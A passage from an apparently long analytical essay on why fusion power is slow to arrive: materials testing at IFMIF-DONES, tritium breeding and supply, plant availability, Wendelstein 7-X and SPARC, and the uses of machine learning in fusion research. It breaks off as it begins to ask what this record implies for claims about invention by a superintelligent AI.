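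The most advanced project to close the gap is IFMIF-DONES, under construction near Granada in Spain. Its accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei at 40 MeV into a curtain of liquid lithium 25 millimetres thick. Lithium nuclei will strip the neutrons from many of the deuterium nuclei, and these neutrons will continue into steel samples just behind the curtain. The neutron energies have a broad peak around 14 to 16 MeV. The machine should produce up to 7 × 10¹⁶ neutrons per second. In steel, they should produce 12 to 15 helium atoms per million atoms for each dpa, close to DEMO's 11 to 14. The match is poorer for tungsten, because the central samples would collect four to five times too much gas.

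The beam carries 5 megawatts. *Update of the 5 MW Beam-on-Target Requirements* (Podadera, Cara and colleagues, 2024) allows a peak of 700 watts per square millimetre on the lithium, 70 times the continuous limit for a divertor plate. The lithium can withstand this because it flows at 15 metres a second, so each part of it spends only a few thousandths of a second in the beam.

Getting such an accelerator to run continuously is hard. Ibarra and Hasegawa report that a prototype in Japan accelerated nearly the full current to 5 MeV in 2024, but only for about a minute, with the beam on 8.75 per cent of the time. The parts that feed radio power into the prototype tend to overheat. An American machine had accelerated a continuous proton beam of similar current to 6.7 MeV about twenty years earlier, so continuous operation looks attainable, but nobody has run such a beam at 40 MeV.

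The idea dates from the early 1980s, when an American project called FMIT proposed firing a 35 MeV beam at lithium. An international design followed in the 1990s. The present project formally entered its construction phase in March 2023. Ibarra and colleagues expected work on the main building to begin in 2025, full power in 2034 and the first set of irradiated samples before 2040. Europa Press' *DONES actualiza el acceso a nuevos observadores al proyecto de materiales* reports that work on the main building began in August 2026 and that the steering committee considers this on time. In September crews were still preparing the ground and expected to start on the structure about two months later, according to Granada es Noticia's *Arrancan en Escúzar las obras del edificio que albergará el acelerador*. The regional government now says the facility will operate from 2035 to 2055, according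 to Sur in English's *Regional government aims to make Andalucía world reference in nuclear fusion* (2026).

Similar projects elsewhere are further behind. Japan has a related design, A-FNS, but had announced no formal schedule when Ibarra and colleagues wrote. Participants in a 2022 workshop wanted an American source by 2028 or earlier, according to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. By March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had narrowed sixteen concepts to six, but was still reviewing whether it needed such a source and what it would cost.

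Money has again been the main obstacle, although DONES will cost only a small fraction of what ITER does.

### How long it takes to qualify a material

Once a source exists, the remaining wait is set by the rate at which it does damage:

calendar years = dose / (dpa per full-power year × share of the year in operation)

DONES can focus its beam on a small volume, about a tenth of a litre, where steel would suffer at least 23 dpa per full-power year. Its designers expect to run for 255 days a year, or 70 per cent of the time. A dose of 50 dpa then takes

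50 / (23 × 0.7) ≈ 3.1 years

The specification is less than three, which requires a slightly higher rate. With a wider beam, 0.3 litres of samples receive about 12.5 dpa per full-power year, so 20 dpa takes about 2.3 years. The table extends the calculation to other doses, including the 150 dpa that Fischer listed in 2005 as a goal for DEMO.

| Source of neutrons | Years to 20 dpa | Years to 50 dpa | Years to 150 dpa |
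|---|---|---|---|
| DONES, narrow beam | 1.2 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| DONES, wide beam | 2.3 | 5.7 | 17 |
| American source as specified in 2022 | 1.8 to 4 | 4.5 to 10 | 14 to 30 |
| Illustrative plant, running 80 per cent of the time | 1.7 | 4.2 | 12.5 |

DONES would age steel barely faster than the power plant itself would. After irradiation, laboratories would need about two more years to remove, distribute and test the samples. Engineers need more than one sample per condition because brittle materials fail at widely varying loads. They also need data at several temperatures, and for welds as well as plain metal.

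Ibarra and colleagues sketch a programme for roughly the first ten years. It begins with a short trial, followed by three campaigns of about two years each, starting with ordinary fusion steels. *Overview of the DONES Experimental Programme* (Ibarra, Cara and colleagues, 2025) names EUROFER97, a European steel whose ingredients lose their radioactivity fairly quickly, as an early candidate. A fifth campaign lasts four years and takes a wide range of samples to 50 dpa. If the machine reaches full power in 2034 and no campaign slips, its results would arrive in about 2046.

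The DONES design leaves room for a second accelerator, which would double the beam power and cut the time needed to reach 50 dpa to roughly a year and a half. Testing would still take two years. Faster irradiation may also change the type of damage, since displaced atoms and helium have less time to move and cluster between collisions.

Ion beams are quicker still. An accelerator that fires iron nuclei at steel can deliver a thousandth of a dpa per second, reaching 50 dpa in 14 hours, and further beams can add helium and hydrogen at the same time. But the nuclei penetrate only about a micrometre, less than the width of a typical grain, so researchers cannot cut a normal test piece from the damaged layer. The dose rate is also thousands of times that in a power plant. Protons of 20 to 30 MeV reach deeper and produce a realistic amount of helium, though the useful layer is still thin. Ibarra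 and colleagues see both methods as ways to discard poor materials before the long tests begin.

A trusted computer model could replace some of the tests. It would have to follow cascades that last a trillionth of a second and also predict how defects gather over several years, which is about 10²⁰ times longer. Modellers can treat each timescale separately and pass results from one to the next, but they still need neutron data at high doses to check the result, and nobody has those data. Good models would probably reduce the number of irradiations more than they would shorten each one.

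The remaining shortcut is to skip the test and learn from the first plants. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026) reports that the company expects its first ARC plant to generate electricity in the early 2030s, before DONES reaches full power. The original ARC study notes that little was known about how its nickel alloy would behave under fusion neutrons, and gives 6 to 12 months as the hoped-for minimum life of the inner vessel. Skipping the test saves years if the parts are easy to replace, but the owner has to shut down a power station to learn the material's limits.

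### The tritium supply

Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so hardly any exists in nature. Most of the civil supply comes from heavy-water fission reactors, chiefly in Canada. Deuterium in their water sometimes absorbs a neutron and becomes tritium, which the operators remove to protect their workers. Each reactor makes roughly 0.1 kilograms a year. The world's civil stock is about 25 to 30 kilograms, and decay removes 5.5 per cent of it every year. Without additions, a stock of 25 kilograms would shrink to about 12 by 2039, when ITER is due to begin burning tritium.

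A gigawatt of fusion power requires 3.5 × 10²⁰ reactions per second, each of which consumes one tritium nucleus, or 56 kilograms of tritium in a full-power year. The illustrative plant, which needs 2.5 gigawatts of fusion to produce 1 gigawatt of electricity, would burn 140 kilograms a year, as much as more than a thousand heavy-water reactors produce. At the commonly quoted price of $30,000 per gram, that tritium would cost about $4 billion a year, while the electricity would sell for less than $700 million. A D-T plant therefore has to make its own tritium.

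It would do so in a breeding blanket, a lithium-bearing layer behind the first wall that also carries away the heat. The two kinds of lithium react with neutrons as follows:

⁶Li + neutron → tritium + helium + 4.8 MeV

⁷Li + neutron → tritium + helium + neutron − 2.5 MeV

Lithium-6 can produce tritium with neutrons of any speed, but it makes up only about 7.5 per cent of natural lithium, so most designs use lithium enriched in lithium-6. Lithium-7 needs a fast neutron to produce tritium, but the reaction also releases a slower neutron.

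Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, leaving none to spare. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast one strikes. If 15 of every 100 fusion neutrons hit the divertor or escape through openings for heating and instruments, the other 85 enter the blanket, where they might multiply to 130. If steel and other materials absorb 20 of these, 110 are left to make tritium, and the breeding ratio is 1.10. If they absorb 30, the ratio is 1 and the plant slowly runs out of fuel, because tritium also decays and some stays trapped in the walls.

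Calculations for complete plants usually give tritium breeding ratios between about 1.05 and 1.2. *MANTA* (2024), an American pilot plant design, would need a ratio of at least 1.02 to keep itself supplied, and its designers assumed 1.10 to leave a margin. The illustrative plant would have to buy 1.4 kilograms of tritium a year for each 0.01 its ratio fell short.

### Tritium in circulation

The blanket is only part of the fuel system, because most injected tritium leaves the plasma unburned. *Tritium-Lean Fusion Power Plants with Asymmetric Deuterium-Tritium Transport and Pumping* (2024) gives the example of a plant that burns 2 per cent of the tritium it injects, so pumps have to recover 49 kilograms from the exhaust for every kilogram burned. The illustrative plant burns 0.38 kilograms a day, so at that rate it would inject 19. If cleaning the exhaust took four hours, the processing equipment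 would hold about 3 kilograms. With 5 per cent burned and one hour of processing, it would hold 0.3 kilograms.

The owner needs this tritium, plus a reserve for breakdowns, before the blanket has produced any. In *Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium-tritium fuel cycle*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) modelled the whole tritium circuit for a plant with 3 gigawatts of fusion power. They found that the plant would need about 11 kilograms to start if 2 per cent of the tritium burned and processing took four hours, and less than 5 kilograms if 5 per cent burned and processing took one hour. The world's stock would start two plants at 11 kilograms each. Abdou and colleagues also concluded that the physics and technology of the day could not make a plant self-sufficient in tritium.

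Later designs are more promising. *MANTA* needs only 440 grams of tritium and would breed enough to start another plant of its kind every six months. It needs less partly because its fusion power is less than a sixth of that in Abdou's example, and partly because of the assumption that tritium will be processed quickly. Lumsdaine and Wirth (2025), in *Perspectives on US test facilities towards development of a fusion pilot plant*, call for a facility to test processing rates orders of magnitude above the current state of the art.

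A start-up stock of tritium is also easier to find than a yearly supply. Fission plants can make it by irradiating lithium, as one in Tennessee already does for American weapons. Konishi and colleagues, in a 2017 paper whose title calls the initial loading a "myth", considered starting a fusion plant without any tritium. Deuterium fusing with itself produces some tritium and some neutrons, which breed more tritium in the blanket. The plant would have to draw power for weeks or months before it could sell any.

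The breeding ratio is the more serious uncertainty, because it rests on calculation. The calculated ratios for several detailed designs exceed 1, but only by a few per cent, and errors in nuclear data or a few more openings in the blanket could use up that margin. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical essay, still went beyond the evidence when it called a self-sustained tritium chain "absolutely impossible". In *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020), American researchers placed breeding blankets at 1 to 2 on the nine-step scale of technical readiness.

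As of late 2026, nobody has run a complete breeding blanket. *Advancing Tritium Self-Sufficiency in Fusion Power Plants* (2024) describes the BABY experiment, in which researchers irradiated about 100 millilitres of molten salt with 14 MeV neutrons and measured the tritium released. The tritium emerged mainly as hydrogen gas, although they had expected a fluoride, which corrodes metal and needs different equipment to collect. A sample this small catches few neutrons, so the experiment cannot show whether a full blanket would reach a breeding ratio of 1.

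The next step up is LIBRTI, a £220 million British programme building a test facility at Culham around a 14 MeV neutron source. According to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026), the programme aims to demonstrate net tritium production, and the company will build the first test pieces. ITER is also due to carry small test blankets, but it will buy the tritium it burns. Ibarra and colleagues propose testing single blanket cells at DONES, where the neutron flux would be much closer to a power plant's. Those tests would lack a plant's magnetic field, which pushes on flowing liquid metal and can slow it.

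### How much of the year a plant could run

Neutrons make the inside of the machine so radioactive that nobody can enter it. Robots have to cut the cooling pipes, lift out blanket segments that weigh tens of tonnes, install new ones and reweld the pipes. JET's engineers demonstrated much of this approach when they replaced its wall, largely with remote-controlled arms, but the shutdown lasted about a year and a half.

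Helium makes the welding harder because the heat of a weld gathers the gas into bubbles that crack the metal. *ARC* reports that this problem may begin at about 1 helium atom per million atoms. The tank around ARC's blanket would reach that level in less than two years, even though it receives far less damage than the inner vessel.

The share of the year that a plant runs is its availability. It follows from the time lost for each year of running:

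availability = 1 / (1 + years of planned repair + years of unplanned repair, both per year of running)

At 15 dpa per full-power year, a wall that lasts for 50 dpa has to be changed every 3.3 years of running. If the work takes eight months, the planned loss is 0.2. Suppose that the blanket has 100 segments and that each fails on average once in 50 years. One of them then fails every six months, and if each repair takes two months, the unplanned loss is 0.33. The availability is

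1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.33) ≈ 65 per cent

At that availability, the plant's electricity would cost about $176 per megawatt-hour, compared with $143 if it ran 80 per cent of the time. A wall that lasted only 20 dpa would lower the availability to 55 per cent and raise the cost to about $210. Fission plants commonly run 80 to 90 per cent of the time, but reaching that level took decades of practice, and crews can replace their fuel in a few weeks from outside the reactor vessel.

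No one has the failure records needed to turn this example into a forecast. A segment that failed once in 50 years would be very reliable for a component full of welds, hot coolant and radiation damage. Engineers have not yet tested a segment under working conditions. The first plants will probably run for much less than 65 per cent of the year.

Low availability would also threaten the fuel supply, because stored tritium keeps decaying while the plant is shut down and the blanket makes none. Abdou and colleagues calculated that a plant could not sustain its own tritium supply if it ran less than 10 per cent of the time, and could do so with reasonable confidence only if it ran more than 50 per cent of the time.

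## Wendelstein 7-X and SPARC: how far calculation can replace trial

Engineers cannot yet calculate how steel ages under fusion neutrons, so they have to build a neutron source and wait for samples to age in it. The magnetic field around a set of coils is much easier to predict, because its equations have been known since the nineteenth century and computers can solve them as accurately as needed. Two machines show how many experiments such calculations can replace. Wendelstein 7-X (W7-X), a stellarator in Greifswald, Germany, uses a field that physicists chose by computer in the 1980s. SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts, is meant to raise gain from the best value of the 1990s to about 10 in a single step.

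### Why a hot stellarator leaks

A stellarator needs no large current in its plasma, so it can run continuously and avoids a tokamak's disruptions. But Spitzer's stellarators lost their plasma quickly, and small errors in their coils probably contributed.

Beidler, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Demonstration of reduced neoclassical energy transport in Wendelstein 7-X* that a stellarator loses energy even with perfect coils, and that this loss grows with temperature. A tokamak's field is the same all the way around the ring, but a stellarator's twisted coils add a ripple, so the field gets stronger and weaker along each line. A charged particle loses forward speed as it moves into a stronger field, and a particle with little forward speed turns back. It then bounces between two regions of strong field instead of travelling around the plasma. Its upward or downward drift never cancels,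 so it moves steadily toward the wall until a collision frees it.

The size of the leak follows from a random walk. If the ripple has depth ε, it traps a fraction of the particles proportional to √ε. They drift at a speed *v* for a time proportional to ε/ν, where ν is the collision rate. Heat then spreads at the rate

*D* ∝ fraction × (distance drifted)² / time ∝ ε^(3/2) *v*² / ν

In a hotter plasma the particles drift faster and collide less often, so both changes increase the leak. For a ring of radius *R* and a field *B*, the total power lost this way is

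power lost ∝ ε^(3/2) *T*^(9/2) / (*RB*²)

Doubling the temperature increases the loss about 23-fold, and going from 2.5 to 10 keV increases it about 500-fold. The corresponding loss in a tokamak rises only with the square root of temperature. A larger ring or a stronger field would reduce the loss, but both are expensive. Making the ripple ten times shallower reduces the loss about 32-fold and requires only a better shape.

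### Choosing a field by computer

In the 1980s Jürgen Nührenberg and other physicists at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Garching searched for that shape. They described the plasma's outer surface by its distance *R* from the ring's axis and its height *Z*:

*R* = Σ *R*ₘₙ cos(*m*θ − 5*n*φ)  and  *Z* = Σ *Z*ₘₙ sin(*m*θ − 5*n*φ)

The angle θ runs the short way round the ring and φ runs the long way, and the 5 makes the shape repeat five times. A few dozen coefficients define the surface, which together with the pressure largely determines the field inside. A program calculated that field, estimated its leaks and stability, changed the coefficients slightly and repeated the calculation. Another program then worked out which coils would produce the chosen field.

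The result looks like a pentagon from above. The field is strongest in the corners, where it curves most, so most of the particles trapped by the ripple are in the straighter sides, where they drift slowly. The physicists also wanted the plasma to stay stable at high pressure, drive little current of its own and hold fast particles, such as the helium nuclei produced by fusion. No single coil setting is best for all these goals. The standard setting has the smallest ripple, while the high-mirror setting holds fast particles better but has a ripple 2.5 to 3.5 times as deep.

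A computer could compare many magnetic fields in the time it took to wind one coil. The institute built only one intermediate machine, the partly optimised W7-AS, which ran from 1988 to 2002.

Building W7-X took much longer than designing it. The German government and its partners approved the machine in 1996, and it produced its first plasma in December 2015, nearly ten years later than first planned. EUROfusion's *Wendelstein 7-X concept proves its efficiency* attributes the shapes of its ring of 50 superconducting coils to "sophisticated optimisation calculations", but the coils were very hard to manufacture. Engineers had to repair insulation and strengthen supports. NCSX, a smaller optimised stellarator at Princeton, also needed coils that were harder to make than to specify. The American government cancelled it in 2008, after its estimated cost had risen from about $100 million to $170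 million.

Before the first high-power experiments at Greifswald, physicists sent a thin electron beam along the magnetic field lines of the empty ring and watched where it struck a fluorescent rod. The field lines matched the design to better than one part in 100,000.

### The test of September 2018

In most W7-X plasmas, turbulence carried out so much heat that nobody could tell whether the accurate magnetic field kept the ripple loss small. Beidler and colleagues therefore looked for a plasma with unusually little turbulence.

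They chose a plasma from 18 September 2018. Operators had fired 28 pellets of frozen hydrogen into it at 30 per second, which raised its central density above 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. With only 4.5 megawatts of heating, its central temperature exceeded 2.5 keV and it stored 1.02 megajoules. It held that energy for about 0.23 seconds, or one energy confinement time.

Beidler and colleagues then calculated how much heat would escape through ripple alone if a plasma with the same density and temperature were held in other magnetic fields. Their main comparison was the Large Helical Device in Japan, the only stellarator of similar size, which they scaled to the same plasma volume and field strength (2.5 tesla). In parts of that plasma the calculated loss exceeded the total heating power, so a machine with that field could not have sustained the plasma. In W7-X's standard field the loss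 stayed well below the heating power.

The test combines measurements of one plasma with several calculations of losses, so an error in the theory of ripple losses would undermine it. But groups in several countries had checked their codes against one another, and no published stellarator result had shown losses below the theoretical minimum. The measured electric field inside the plasma also agreed with the theory. The prediction of the 1980s therefore appears to have been right.

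But it was right for the standard setting. The high-mirror field would have leaked more than twice as much, with a peak loss nearly equal to the heating power. Power plant designs based on W7-X all use variants of the high-mirror field. Beidler and colleagues consider its ripple small enough for a reactor. Such a reactor would have about 1,500 cubic metres of plasma, roughly fifty times W7-X's volume.

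### Turbulence, the loss nobody had optimised

The designers could not minimise turbulence because no computer in the 1980s could simulate it in such a field. In ordinary W7-X plasmas, fuelled with gas at the edge, the nuclei stayed at about 1.5 keV even when operators increased the microwave heating.

A density that rises steeply towards the centre suppresses the main kind of turbulence, which draws its energy from the temperature gradient of the nuclei. In many machines a steep density gradient drives other waves instead, but W7-X's magnetic field suppresses most of those too. Theorists worked out this advantage long after the field was designed. Grulke, Acton and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of Wendelstein 7-X high-performance operation* that turbulence spreads heat at about 1.2 square metres per second in plasmas with a flat density profile and about 0.25 in those with a steep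 one.

Operators use two methods to make the density profile steep. In 2024 they switched the heating to neutral beams for a few seconds, which built up a dense centre, and then added microwaves. The nuclei reached about 3 keV, and the plasma kept its heat 30 to 40 per cent longer than a formula fitted to earlier stellarators predicts. The triple product was 1.13 × 10²⁰ keV seconds per cubic metre, a record for stellarators. That is a quarter of the minimum for a gain of 1, but the comparison overstates how close the machine is, because fusion heating in a D-T plasma at 3 keV could not replace the energy lost as X-rays.

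This state lasted about two seconds, as long as the beams could run. Frozen pellets can maintain it for longer. In May 2025 a new injector fired about 90 of them over 43 seconds, and the plasma kept roughly half the record triple product throughout. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research* (2025) initially announced a world record for long plasmas. Four weeks later the institute added that JET had comparable unpublished results, sustained for up to 60 seconds. W7-X's result is still impressive because JET's plasma had three times the volume.

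Problems with the injector varied the size of the pellets during the campaigns of 2024 and 2025. In *Pellet-Size Scaling of Quasi-Steady-State Plasma Performance in Wendelstein 7-X*, Fujii, Villalobos Granados and colleagues (2026) used this variation to compare pellets of different sizes. The first few pellets, with help from extra heating, raised the plasma's stored energy from about 0.4 to 1 megajoule, but later pellets did not raise it further. A hotter, denser plasma evaporates a pellet nearer the edge, where it flattens the density profile instead of steepening it. Larger pellets get further in before they evaporate. The energy a plasma could sustain rose with pellet size to the power 0.68, so doubling the pellet size would allow about 60 per cent more.

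The standard model of evaporating pellets predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. The hydrogen ended up much deeper than the model predicts, probably because the cloud from each pellet moves inward after it evaporates. The data behind the trend cover only one coil setting and a narrow range of heating power, and the next experiments will have to test whether it continues for larger pellets.

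W7-X has also not yet reached its design pressure, a plasma average of 4 per cent of the magnetic field's pressure. Grulke and colleagues give the record as 2.8 per cent, which operators reached by lowering the field to 1.7 tesla because they lacked the heating power to reach it at full field. The plasma that took in the most energy received 1.8 gigajoules, a tenth of the design figure, and ran for 363 seconds before a cooling fault in the microwave system ended it. Xataka's *Europa vuelve a poner a prueba una de sus grandes apuestas* reports that a plasma in February 2023 lasted longer, 8 minutes, but took in only 1.3 gigajoules, and that the goal for the autumn 2026 campaign is more than 500 seconds and 6 gigajoules.

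### A stronger field for SPARC

SPARC's designers used a field shape that physicists already understood and made it stronger. Their reason is the relation between field strength and fusion power. For stability, a plasma's pressure *p* must stay below some fraction β of the field's pressure, which grows with *B*². Fusion reactions per cubic metre grow with *n*²⟨σv⟩. Between about 10 and 20 keV the reactivity ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly as *T*², so fusion power grows with *n*²*T*², the square of the pressure:

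fusion power per cubic metre ∝ *p*² ∝ β²*B*⁴

At the same β, doubling the field gives sixteen times the power from each cubic metre.

| | JET (1997) | ITER (planned) | SPARC (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field at plasma centre (tesla) | 3.6 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Ring radius (metres) | 3.0 | 6.2 | 1.85 |
| Plasma volume (cubic metres) | 80 | 830 | 20 |
| Fusion power (megawatts) | 16 | 500 | 140 |
| Fusion power per cubic metre (megawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7 |
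| Scientific gain | 0.63 | 10 | about 11 |

SPARC's field is 2.3 times ITER's, which by the fourth-power rule would give 28 times the power per cubic metre. The planned value is about 12 times ITER's because the designers chose a lower β to stay further from the limit at which the plasma becomes unstable.

SPARC's magnetic field comes from high-temperature superconductors (HTS), which carry current without resistance at higher temperatures and in stronger fields than older superconductors. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first of them at an IBM laboratory near Zurich in 1986. Within a year, other physicists found a related ceramic that works above the temperature of liquid nitrogen. But the ceramic is brittle and carries current poorly unless its crystals line up. Manufacturers spent about two decades learning to grow it on metal tape as a film a few thousandths of a millimetre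 thick. Most of the funding for this work came from governments and companies that wanted better power cables, motors and generators.

Fusion engineers cool the tape to about 20 kelvin, far below the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where it still carries large currents in fields above 20 tesla. The tape has to work in such strong fields because the field of a ring-shaped magnet is strongest at the coils near the hole and weaker in the plasma. ITER's niobium-tin coils reach nearly 12 tesla at the conductor to produce 5.3 tesla in the plasma.

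No calculation could show that a large coil of this tape would work. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the company's website, Shankland (2026) recalls that outside experts worried most about SPARC's magnets. CFS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent three years on a prototype about 3 metres high, which reached 20 tesla in September 2021. Its electrical behaviour agreed with the computer models. In the final test, the team cut off the current to see whether the coil could safely absorb its own energy, and the heat damaged part of the winding. A prototype of a second kind of magnet, for SPARC's changing fields, followed in 2024.

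The tape removed a limit on magnetic field strength that fusion researchers had not been able to remove themselves. MIT's small copper tokamaks had shown the value of a strong field decades earlier, but their magnets overheated within seconds. Plasma physicists could have written down the fourth-power rule in 1980, but they had no material that would let them use it in a power plant.

### The gain predicted before operation

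In 2020, SPARC's design team published a projected gain of about 11 and a fusion power of 140 megawatts, based on the confinement formula fitted to earlier tokamaks. Pablo Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues at MIT calculated a gain of about 9 from a simplified theory of turbulence combined with a model of the plasma's edge. They checked the theory against a few full simulations of turbulence and found reasonable agreement.

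The two methods are not fully independent, because physicists developed and tested the theoretical models on many of the same tokamaks. The team therefore set a much lower official goal, a gain above 2, and calculated that SPARC would reach it even if confinement were 30 per cent worse than the formula gives.

Such a wide margin is necessary because the gain is very sensitive to confinement. At a gain of 11, helium nuclei supply 28 megawatts and outside heating 12.7, a total of 40.7. In the formula, stored energy rises only with heating power to the power 0.31. If confinement is worse by a factor *H*, keeping the same stored energy requires

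heating power = 40.7 / *H*^(1/0.31) megawatts

For *H* = 0.95 this is 48 megawatts, of which outside heating has to supply 20, and the gain falls to 7. For *H* = 0.9 the gain falls to about 5, and the plasma would need slightly more outside heating than the machine is due to have. Individual plasmas in the database commonly differ from the formula by 15 per cent, so a predicted gain of 11 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three without any new physics.

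SPARC's plasma may also behave in new ways, because at a gain of 11 helium nuclei would supply 69 per cent of the heat, compared with 11 per cent in JET's best plasma. These nuclei move much faster than the others and can drive waves that throw them out of the plasma before they have given up their energy. Simulations suggest that SPARC can tolerate this, but no tokamak has run with helium nuclei supplying most of the heat.

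A gain above 1 is a much safer prediction. Phil Snyder, the company's head of plasma physics, told Shankland that SPARC had margin to reach it. The operators could run the magnets at full strength in the ordinary low-confinement state, or use a weaker field in the high-confinement mode, so they have an alternative if they are wrong about one of them. TFTR's shortfall is still a reason for caution, but SPARC's designers, unlike TFTR's, have allowed for the fact that strong heating shortens the confinement time.

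### How far SPARC and ARC have got

CFS, founded in 2018, originally expected to run SPARC in 2025. In late July 2026 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was about 80 per cent complete, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. He gave no new completion date. A May 2026 press report, reposted on Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026), says workers had begun installing the second half of the 96-ton vacuum vessel and that operation would start in 2027. At the end of August the company expected to start "in coming months" and had tested 13 of the 18 main ring magnets. A company engineer described their performance as practically identical.

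These are all company statements. The claim about the magnets is the easiest to believe, because a test shows whether a coil reaches its current. "80 per cent complete" is vaguer, since the final stage of building a first machine includes joining systems that have never worked together. SPARC's goal is scientific gain, not wall-plug gain, and it has no turbine, although some reports say it will produce more energy than it consumes.

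Small size also creates problems. Heat leaves a tokamak in a stripe that gets narrower as the field circling the plasma gets stronger, and in SPARC the stripe could be only a few tenths of a millimetre wide at the plasma's edge. The operators plan to sweep the heat back and forth across the plates during pulses of about ten seconds, but sweeping would not be enough in a plant that runs for months. A disruption would also release a current of 8.7 million amperes in a small chamber.

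ARC, the power plant planned to follow SPARC, should deliver 400 megawatts to the grid from a site in Chesterfield County, Virginia. POWER reports that the company applied for a grid connection in April 2026, was still seeking permits in July and hoped to deliver electricity in the early 2030s. In June the company published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics and said that they "confirm the key physics". The papers can show that the design is consistent with present theory, but the measurements to test it have to come from SPARC.

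The dates leave little time for this. If SPARC starts in 2027 and ARC in 2032, engineers have five years to learn from one machine and finish the other. Becker's objection that companies leave no time to bring a new machine up to its best performance applies here. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies set a target of 2035 to 2040 for electricity from an American pilot plant, and called even that ambitious. Money is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised another $1 billion in July 2026, the most any fusion company had raised at once since its own $1.8 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). POWER puts the company's total at $4 billion.

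### What AI has shortened so far

Researchers have also used machine learning to replace some of the trials that remain once a machine exists. In an early success in 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to control the shape of the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne with 19 control coils. Engineers normally design a set of controllers for each new shape. Degrave's team instead trained the network in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma close to the desired shape. On the real machine, the network set the voltages of all the coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma's edge within about a centimetre of the target. It also kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

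Training the network in simulation shortened the design of the controller and avoided the risk of damaging a tokamak. This was possible because the equations for a plasma's shape are accurate enough to train on. The experiment was not meant to improve confinement, and it did not raise the fusion gain.

Tearing modes are harder to simulate, so Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues (2024) trained a network on records of past plasmas from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The network estimated the risk of a tearing mode up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and a controller adjusted the beam heating and the plasma's shape to keep that risk low and the pressure high. The controlled plasma stayed stable in conditions where a comparable plasma with preset heating developed a tearing mode. This shows that the method can work, but the team tested too few plasmas to establish how often it fails. The method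 may save operators some of the search for stable settings, but a new machine such as SPARC starts without an archive of past plasmas to train on.

*Neural network predictions of plasma confinement loss in Wendelstein 7-X pellet-fueled discharges* (2026) applies a similar approach to a stellarator, where the danger is a sudden loss of the improved confinement.

Brian Spears and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to forecast results at the National Ignition Facility, using about 150,000 simulated implosions and corrections from earlier shots. Before the shot of December 2022, it gave a 74 per cent chance of a gain above 1, which the shot achieved. One success is weak evidence for the method, because it was only one and a half times as likely under this forecast as under a coin toss. But the method accounted for flaws in real capsules better than the failed predictions for 2012 had.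 It can help a laboratory choose which designs to test in its few full-power shots, though it needs data from earlier shots for its corrections.

The largest measured savings are in computing time. In 2025 a team from CFS and two American national laboratories trained a network to predict which parts of SPARC's wall lie in the shadow of others and so escape the plasma's heat. The network takes milliseconds per case, compared with about half an hour for the original program, so designers can compare many more wall shapes. It covers only part of one machine and cannot be more accurate than the program it was trained on.

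Livermore has built a design assistant in which AI agents turn a physicist's request into simulations of a fusion capsule, run them on a supercomputer and propose changes. This saves the labour of setting up simulations, but testing a design still requires making the capsule and firing the laser at it.

Digital twins, computer models of a particular machine that engineers keep up to date with its measurements, are at an earlier stage. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced one for SPARC with Siemens and Nvidia, and Mumgaard promised to "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization". Nobody has measured such a saving, because SPARC has not produced a plasma to check the model against. The operators of JT-60SA in Japan also plan to test AI tools in the campaign due to begin at the end of 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *The world’s largest operating tokamak,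 JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning*.

Stellarator designers may gain the most from faster computing, because so much of their work is searching through possible shapes. Modern programs can include turbulence in the search, which Nührenberg's could not, and several companies have based power plant designs on the results. These companies then face the same problem as the builders of W7-X. Thea Energy, an American company, wants to avoid twisted coils by surrounding the plasma with many small, flat ones and using software to set the current in each. Thea Energy (2026) reports that its first full-size coil produced more than 6 tesla. The company still needed trials to develop the coil, but it ran them quickly, going through over 50 versions in a year and a half, or about one every eleven days.

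Proxima Fusion in Munich plans to build a demonstration stellarator, Alpha, and then a power plant, both with HTS magnets. Proxima Fusion's *Kanzler-Reise nach Asien*, an October 2026 press release, says Alpha needs about 20,000 kilometres of HTS tape and the plant another 40,000. The company has signed a statement of intent with the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura to explore making the tape in Lower Saxony, where the two companies have yet to build the factory.

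## What the fusion record implies for invention by superintelligent AI

So far AI has sped up single steps in fusion research, such as setting coil voltages or comparing wall shapes. But some forecasters think a superintelligence could, within a few years, build much of what the laws of physics allow. Fusion power is a useful test of that view because nobody doubts that physics allows it.

### What the forecasters claim

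In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in the AI series *Situational Awareness*, quotes his argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it was hard to think of a problem a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve.

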